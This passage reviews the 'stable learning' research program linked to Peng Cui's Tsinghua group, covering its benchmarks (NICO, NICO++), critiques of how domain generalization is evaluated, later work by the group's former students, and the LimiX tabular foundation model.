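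The NICO++ paper argues that a good benchmark has a lot of covariate shift and little concept shift, because no model can work out from training data that a circle will belong to a different class in the test. This is sensible for photographs, since a dog is still labelled a dog when the weather changes. But stable learning already assumes that concept shift, also called Y|X shift, does not occur, so a good score on NICO++ is little evidence of how a method would cope with it.

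The group used NICO++ for the NICO Challenge, a 2022 competition. *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry in domain generalization. The entry, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, scored 88.16% on the public test set and 75.65% on the private one. Chen, Wang and colleagues credit a multi-objective training framework, data augmentation, and training and inference strategies, none of which is specific to stable learning.

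Researchers outside the group had started using the original NICO earlier. *NAS-OoD* (2021) used it to test an automated search for network designs. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) introduced a harder split of the animal images, with seven contexts per class in training and three more that appear only in testing. Two of its authors, Tan Wang and Hanwang Zhang, later wrote a paper with Cui's group about the NICO Challenge. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) used the same kind of split to study shortcut learning, in which a network relies on easy but misleading cues.

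*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still used NICO but replaced its context labels with a split based on image colour. The researchers wanted training and test images with different backgrounds, but few of NICO's contexts represent distinct environments. Some, such as "eating" and "lying", describe what an animal is doing.

### DomainBed and the group's reply

Even on a good dataset, a comparison is unfair if the competing methods are poorly tuned. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a common framework for testing domain generalization, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the specialized methods. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that many of these methods have weak effects on real images. DomainBed appeared before StableNet and did not test it, but the criticism still applies to StableNet's results because nobody had retuned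 the methods it was compared with.

The group replied by criticizing the test procedure. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023, published at CVPR 2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the DomainBed procedure leaks information about the test domain in two ways.

One way information about the test images can leak is through pretraining. Networks in these tests usually start from parameters learned on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which can closely resemble the test images. Yu and colleagues compared retraining the whole network with retraining only its last layer. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, retraining only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for the whole network, so the training domains had added little to what the network learned from ImageNet. On the sketches in PACS, which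 look much less like ImageNet photographs, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network.

Yu and colleagues then tried self-supervised pretraining, which uses the ImageNet images without their labels. Retraining the whole network on OfficeHome now did better, by 57.3% to 43.4%. They recommend comparing methods with this kind of pretraining or with none. Whether the advantage from labelled pretraining counts as a leak depends on the purpose of the test. Yu and colleagues agree that a hospital that only wants accurate predictions should use the strongest pretrained network it can get. Their recommendation matters to researchers who want to know whether a method learned to generalize from the training domains.

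The other leak occurs when researchers choose a method's settings by looking at test results. To estimate its size, Yu and colleagues compared the best test accuracy over all settings with the test accuracy of the settings that did best on held-out training data. In one NICO++ experiment, the difference was 1.26 percentage points with a single test domain and 0.72 points when the same settings had to be used for three. They therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains.

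They applied both changes to ten methods, although PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome have too few domains to test on more than one at a time. The next table gives each method's rank, with its average accuracy over five datasets in brackets. SWAD averages a network's parameters over many training steps, and RSC suppresses the features the network relies on most.

| Method | Old procedure, ResNet-50 | New procedure, ResNet-50 | New procedure, vision transformer |
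|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 (72.9%) | 1 (69.0%) | 1 (73.8%) |
| CORAL | 2 (70.9%) | 3 (67.8%) | 3 (71.9%) |
| Fishr | 3 (70.2%) | 8 (65.4%) | 6 (71.8%) |
| SagNet | 4 (70.2%) | 9 (65.2%) | 9 (71.2%) |
| Mixup | 5 (69.6%) | 4 (66.3%) | 4 (71.9%) |
| ERM | 6 (69.6%) | 6 (65.7%) | 5 (71.8%) |
| RSC | 7 (69.0%) | 2 (67.9%) | 2 (72.0%) |
| GroupDRO | 8 (67.6%) | 10 (64.9%) | 8 (71.3%) |
| IRM | 9 (67.5%) | 7 (65.5%) | 7 (71.6%) |
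| MMD | 10 (65.8%) | 5 (65.9%) | 10 (67.0%) |

RSC's rise and the fall of Fishr and SagNet suggest that the old procedure rewarded some methods for making good use of ImageNet. Some of the other changes mean little, since only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh with the vision transformer. MMD probably rose to fifth because Yu and colleagues also changed the range of one of its settings after finding that it otherwise failed to train.

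The results under the new procedure are consistent with DomainBed's main finding. ERM ranks near the middle throughout, ahead of at least four of the nine specialized methods. The group did not test StableNet, or any other stable learning method, under its own stricter procedure. RSC, which had beaten StableNet on balanced PACS, came second under both versions of the new procedure.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes another leak. Once a leaderboard publishes test scores, other researchers can adjust their methods to raise them. The textbook suggests publishing only the ranking, but the new leaderboards do not do this. The group's next paper on evaluation, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), covers both how well a model generalizes and which inputs it is safe to use on.

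### Who adopted the method

Far fewer outsiders used the reweighting method than the datasets. Liu and colleagues name two extensions of StableNet, one to graphs and one to language. Shaohua Fan and others at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications developed the graph extension, StableGNN, with Cui as a co-author. The language extension is better evidence of independent adoption because Cui was not an author. Shihan Dou and co-authors at Fudan University used random Fourier features and sample weights to remove dependence among the features of a language model.

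OOD-GNN, another graph method, also decorrelates features as StableNet does. Haoyang Li, Xin Wang, Ziwei Zhang and Wenwu Zhu, all at Tsinghua, wrote the paper without Cui, but Zhang and Zhu had earlier written a survey of deep learning on graphs with him. StableNet's approach had therefore reached Cui's close colleagues. The same four later wrote a survey, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

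*Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation* (2020) is an early example of the label's use. It calls DWR the "state-of-the-art stable learning method" and reruns it on NICO as a baseline for its own technique, which removes only some of the dependence among features. The paper was thus using "stable learning" as the name of a category of methods within about a year of the tutorials.

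Elsewhere, the only evidence that the framing spread is citation. OoD-Bench, a 2022 benchmark with co-authors at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, lists stable learning as one of several research areas, which shows familiarity with the term but not use of the method. No clear case of independent adoption has come to light in recommender systems, medical imaging, or Chinese standards and white papers on trustworthy AI.

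Some reviewers covered the same topics without using the label. *Overview of the Frontier Progress of Causal Machine Learning*, a 2023 Chinese-language review by Li, Xiong and colleagues, divides causal work on robustness into counterfactual data augmentation, calibration of causal effects and invariance learning. They finished revising it in November 2021, before Cui and Athey's article appeared, so the omission is weak evidence about the article's influence. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), an English-language survey, makes a similar case for using causal ideas in prediction but calls the area "causal supervised learning".

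## Where the students went and what they work on, 2019 to 2026

By 2026 the researchers who had developed stable learning at Tsinghua were spread across universities and companies, and few of them still worked on sample reweighting.

| Researcher | Tie to Cui | Latest confirmed position | Recent subject | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun Kuang | Doctoral student, co-advised | Associate professor, Zhejiang University | Causal inference, language models | Undated, newest item September 2024 |
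| Jiashuo Liu | Doctoral student, co-advised | Doctoral candidate, Tsinghua | Evaluation of language models | CV from about 2024, papers to 2026 |
| Renzhe Xu | Doctoral student, co-advised | Assistant professor, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics | Game theory and machine learning | November 2025 |
| Xingxuan Zhang | Co-author since 2021 | Stable AI and Tsinghua | Models for tabular data | June 2026 |
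| Yue He | Student, co-author since 2019 | None confirmed | Data acquisition, tabular data | 2025 |
| Zheyan Shen | Student, co-author since 2017 | None confirmed | Domain generalization | 2023 |

Kuang and Xu list their posts on their home pages, and a conference paper gives Zhang's affiliation. Liu's CV gives June 2025 as the expected end of the doctorate. No first-hand source confirms where He or Shen works now. Xingxuan Zhang's entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp (2026) lists no publications with Shen after 2023.

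### Kuang's return to treatment effects

Kuang has stayed closest to the original method. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction across Unknown Test Data* (2021) selects a subset of examples instead of weighting them all. It borrows from fractional factorial design, in which experiments test only some combinations of factors. With three binary features, four of the eight combinations are enough to make every pair of features independent.

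Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect*, took the idea back to the field it came from. They estimate how much a treatment helps people with particular characteristics $x$:

$$\tau(x)=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes a person would have with and without treatment. Ruoxuan Xiong and Bo Li, both co-authors of the 2018 paper, worked on this one too.

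Suppose a hospital has records for 900 patients aged 30 to 60 and 100 aged 60 to 90. Balancing the treated and untreated groups removes confounding, but a model fitted to the balanced data still minimizes an average error in which younger patients count for 90%. If the drug helps younger patients and harms older ones, the model can have a low average error and still recommend the drug to older patients.

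The paper's method, StableCFR, first resamples the patients so that each region of the feature space contributes in proportion to its size. Both age ranges span 30 years, so each supplies half of the new sample. It then pairs treated patients with similar untreated ones by an "epsilon-greedy" rule, which usually picks the best match but sometimes picks another. In Wu and colleagues' tests on synthetic and real data, StableCFR gave more accurate estimates for underrepresented groups than existing methods did.

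The resampling aims for the same equal shares as the 2018 weight $1/P(x)$, but it is meant to keep the majority from dominating the fit, not to break correlations between features. It also reduces precision. In the hospital example, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 360 because the 100 older patients now count for half of the data.

Kuang's group also extended stable prediction to graphs. A graph neural network represents each node, such as a shopper or a product, partly by combining information from its neighbors. *Stable Prediction on Graphs with Agnostic Distribution Shifts* (2023) reweights what each neighbor contributes and adds a penalty that favors low error across different environments. The tests included recommendation data from five days of a shopping festival, when people's clicks may not reflect their usual preferences.

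*Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shares little with stable learning except the word "stable", which here refers to balance among rewards. Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If they simply add the rewards up, the model may improve on whichever is easiest to raise and neglect the others. To reduce the disparity between rewards, the paper's algorithm keeps adjusting their weights during training. It weights objectives rather than examples, and it doesn't involve an unknown test environment.

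### Liu's search for hidden environments

Liu began with a different weakness of the field. Invariant learning needs labelled environments, but many datasets merge several sources and lose the labels. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tries to recover them by alternating between two steps:

1. Using the features it currently considers noisy, the algorithm sorts examples into groups in which those features relate to the outcome differently.
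2. Treating the groups as environments, it looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. The remaining features go back to step 1.

If merged records come from one hospital where income predicts survival and another where it does not, step 1 should separate the two, and step 2 should then reject income. For the second step, the method minimizes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}L^{e}(\theta)+\lambda\,\text{trace}\left(\text{Var}_{e}\left(\nabla_\theta L^{e}(\theta)\right)\right),$$

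where $L^e$ is the error in group $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L^e$ is the direction in which group $e$ would change the model's parameters. If the groups disagree about that direction, the penalty is large.

The procedure is circular, since good groups require a good guess about which features are noisy, and that guess depends on the groups. Cui co-authored *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which made this objection precise. *ZIN* proved that learning invariant features without environment labels is impossible in general without further assumptions or information, because two datasets can look identical even though the stable feature in one is the noisy feature in the other.

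### How often the relation itself changes

Liu then studied which shifts occur in practice, working with Tianyu Wang, Cui and Hongseok Namkoong of Columbia Business School. Their paper, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2023, and a later version appeared in *Management Science* in 2026. The study covers five tabular datasets, including US census data on income and health insurance and records of traffic accidents and taxi trips. The researchers trained more than 86,000 model configurations and compared their performance between places or periods.

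To find out why a model got worse, they split the loss of performance into parts. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected error at input $x$ in the training environment $P$ and the new environment $Q$, and let $S$ be a distribution over inputs that are common in both. Then

$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{Y|X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

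The middle term compares the errors on the same inputs, so it isolates changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs, called Y|X shift. Among 169 pairs of environments with a large drop in performance, this shift was the main cause in about 80%.

This is a serious problem for methods that assume covariate shift, including most of the group's own. Suppose 60% of people with a certain education and job have high incomes in the state used for training, but only 30% do in another state. Reweighting the training data by education and job alone leaves the first figure at 60%, whatever the weights. The model will still predict a high income for these people, and it will be wrong about 70% of them in the second state.

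Such a shift often means that the table lacks a relevant column. In the comparison between California and Puerto Rico, adding information about English proficiency reduced the loss in performance. When a feature is missing, a difference in who lives in a place can look like a change in the relation between the features and the outcome. This matters for stable learning because the 2018 paper assumed that all confounders were observed. The 80% figure covers only pairs with large drops in five mostly American datasets, so it doesn't estimate how common such shifts are in medical records or photographs. But it shows that the assumption fails in the kind of data for which the group designed its first methods.

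Liu's recent work is on evaluating language models. *FutureX* (2025), which Liu led, tests how well AI agents predict events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data. An automated pipeline gathers new questions daily and collects the answers once they are known. The first report compared 25 models. Its contributors included researchers from Fudan, Stanford, Princeton and ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's parent company. Liu was also a core contributor to the evaluation system for ByteDance's Seed1.8 model. These credits show that Liu has worked closely with ByteDance Seed, but they do not establish a job title or confirm that it employs Liu.

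Like stable learning, FutureX deals with performance on unfamiliar data, but it uses none of stable learning's methods. In 2026 Liu also worked on *TERMS-Bench*, a test of negotiating agents, with Susan Athey and others. Kuang had visited Athey's Stanford group in 2017.

### Xu's games and He's data budgets

Xu completed the doctorate in 2024 and now works mainly on combining machine learning with algorithmic game theory, which studies systems whose participants act in their own interest. Xu began moving into this area under Cui, who co-wrote Xu's 2022 paper on regulating personalized prices. *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) studies players who must learn what each option is worth while competing for it. Suppose two video makers can choose between a topic worth 10 and a topic worth 6, and split the value if they choose the same one. If both choose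 the better topic, each gets 5, so either could do better by switching alone and getting 6. The paper gives a strategy that lets players who don't know these values learn them and still approach an equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching alone.

*Heterogeneous Data Game* (Xu, Wang and Li, 2025) is closer to the earlier work in that environments are still central, but it studies which models a market will produce. Several companies offer competing models to many data sources, and each source picks among them. The paper finds that the companies may all settle on the same model, specialize in different sources, or never reach a stable outcome.

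Xu has not dropped reweighting altogether. *Stable Cox Regression for Survival Analysis under Distribution Shifts* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), with He and Cui among the co-authors, applies it to the time until an event such as death. The Cox model writes a patient's risk at time $t$ as

$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\exp(x^{T}\beta),$$

where $h_0$ is a baseline risk shared by all patients. The method fits $\beta$ to data reweighted in the usual way. Fan, Xu and colleagues tested it on clinical and molecular data from separate groups of patients. This is stable learning in nearly its original form, applied to a new kind of outcome.

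He turned from correcting a training set to deciding what should go into it. *Domain-wise Data Acquisition to Improve Performance under Distribution Shift* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a buyer who can afford only a limited number of labelled examples from several domains. After each purchase, the method compares the accumulated data with unlabelled examples from the test domain to choose which domain to buy from next. A hospital could use it to choose which other hospitals' records to pay for, but it would first need unlabelled data on its own patients. The method therefore drops the original condition that the test environment is unknown, which is sensible when the buyer already knows where the model will run.

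### Zhang's route to tabular models

After StableNet, Zhang looked for better generalization in the training procedure itself. One established idea is to prefer "flat" solutions, where small changes to a network's parameters barely affect its error. The usual measure is the largest rise in the training loss $L$ within a distance $\rho$ of the parameters $\theta$. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*, proposed the steepest slope in that region instead:

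$$R^{(1)}_{\rho}(\theta)=\rho\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\rho}\|\nabla L(\theta')\|.$$

This detects a surface that rises and falls steeply but only by small amounts. A second 2023 paper combined the two measures for domain generalization. Neither method removes dependence between features.

Zhang then tested how well large pretrained models perform under distribution shift. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that models that process both images and text performed poorly on unfamiliar material such as medical and molecular images, mainly because they had difficulty connecting what they extracted from an image to the right label. Worked examples in the prompt helped considerably, but they helped less when they came from a different domain or contained a spurious correlation.

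*COUNTS* (2025) moved the tests to locating objects within images. It has about 222,000 images, nearly 1.2 million labelled boxes and 14 kinds of natural shift. In one task, GPT-4o scored 56.7% and Gemini 1.5 scored 28.0%, though both models are now outdated.

Another 2025 study examined in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, could solve new problems of the kinds they had seen in training but failed on other kinds. Training on a wider mix of tasks helped. Zhang's next project relied on in-context learning and a very wide mix of artificial tasks, although its report does not cite this study.

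### LimiX

That project is LimiX, a large structured-data model (LDM), which is pretrained so that it can handle new tables without retraining. *LimiX* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists Zhang and Cui as project leads, Xu and He as core contributors and Liu as a contributor. It does not list Kuang or Shen. The report comes from Tsinghua and Stable AI (Wenzhun Zhineng in Chinese), the company where Cui is chief scientist. His listing as a project lead is first-hand evidence that he had turned to tabular models by September 2025.

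The team pretrains LimiX entirely on artificial tables:

1. A program draws a random causal graph. Each variable is a function of its parents in the graph plus noise, and the functions include small neural networks and decision trees.
2. The program generates rows of data from the graph and selects some of the variables as the columns of a table.
3. It divides the rows into a context, which the model sees in full, and queries, in which it hides 10% to 40% of the cells.
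4. The model predicts the hidden cells from the context and from whatever remains visible in the query.

After LimiX has trained on many such tables, a user can give it a real one. For example, a hospital can enter records of past patients with known outcomes as the context, and records of new patients with the outcome column hidden as the queries. LimiX then predicts the new patients' outcomes without training on the hospital's data.

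The first main model had about 16.5 million parameters and, in the team's tests, beat tuned decision-tree methods on most benchmarks. In *LimiX-2M*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the parameter count to 1.92 million, mainly by giving the model a richer representation of each number. They describe the smaller model as consistently second only to the larger one. In their results, this holds on all six classification benchmarks, but on three of the five regression benchmarks the smaller model also ranked behind AutoGluon, which combines many conventional models, and TabM, a neural network.

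The team's newest model is LimiX-2. *LimiX-2* (LimiX Team, 2026) reports a rating of 1,963 on TabArena, a public benchmark, ahead of every other model in its comparison. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), which uses the first LimiX as a baseline, explains that TabArena uses the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of about 91%. An outside comparison supports the high ranking, at least for classification. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing company Bairong, lists LimiX-2 at 1,929 on TabArena's classification datasets.

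### What LimiX takes from stable learning

The 2025 report tests LimiX on ten datasets from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tables. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Model | Same distribution | Shifted distribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
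| LimiX-16M | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.042 |
| TabICL | 0.847 | 0.799 | 0.048 |
| AutoGluon | 0.842 | 0.797 | 0.045 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.841 | 0.797 | 0.044 |
| CatBoost | 0.840 | 0.793 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost | 0.830 | 0.783 | 0.047 |

LimiX had the best score under shift and the smallest drop, but only by 0.002 over TabPFN-v2, another pretrained model. The *LimiX* report suggests that causal data and masked training teach the model robust relationships rather than superficial correlations. Causal data alone cannot explain the lead, because TabPFN-v2 and TabICL were also trained on tables generated by causal models. The shift experiment does not test masking separately.

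LimiX's pretraining also doesn't specifically train the model to ignore noisy features. Context and query rows come from the same causal graph, so a spurious correlation in the context also holds in the queries, and using it improves the model's predictions. Stable learning was designed to remove this incentive. An optional step in LimiX does give more influence to the context rows most relevant to each query, but it selects them by similarity to the query, not to make features independent. The LimiX report cites two of the group's surveys on OOD generalization but none of its reweighting papers.

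Reweighting and LimiX are therefore linked mainly by people and aims, but they also address the same technical problem. Reweighting helps when data are scarce or the model has the wrong form, and LimiX addresses both weaknesses by applying what it learned from millions of artificial examples to a small table. The LimiX Team also reports that LimiX-2's attention across columns shows which variables are directly linked in a causal graph, which continues the group's interest in causality. But LimiX-2's prediction tests use TabArena, TALENT and the team's own BCCO benchmark, and no longer include TableShift.

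Pretraining does not solve the problem that Liu's study found in most of the large drops. If symptoms relate to the outcome differently at a new hospital, a context of the old hospital's patients contains no sign of the change. LimiX makes this easier to fix because the new hospital can add its own labelled patients to the context without retraining the model, but it has to collect those labels first.
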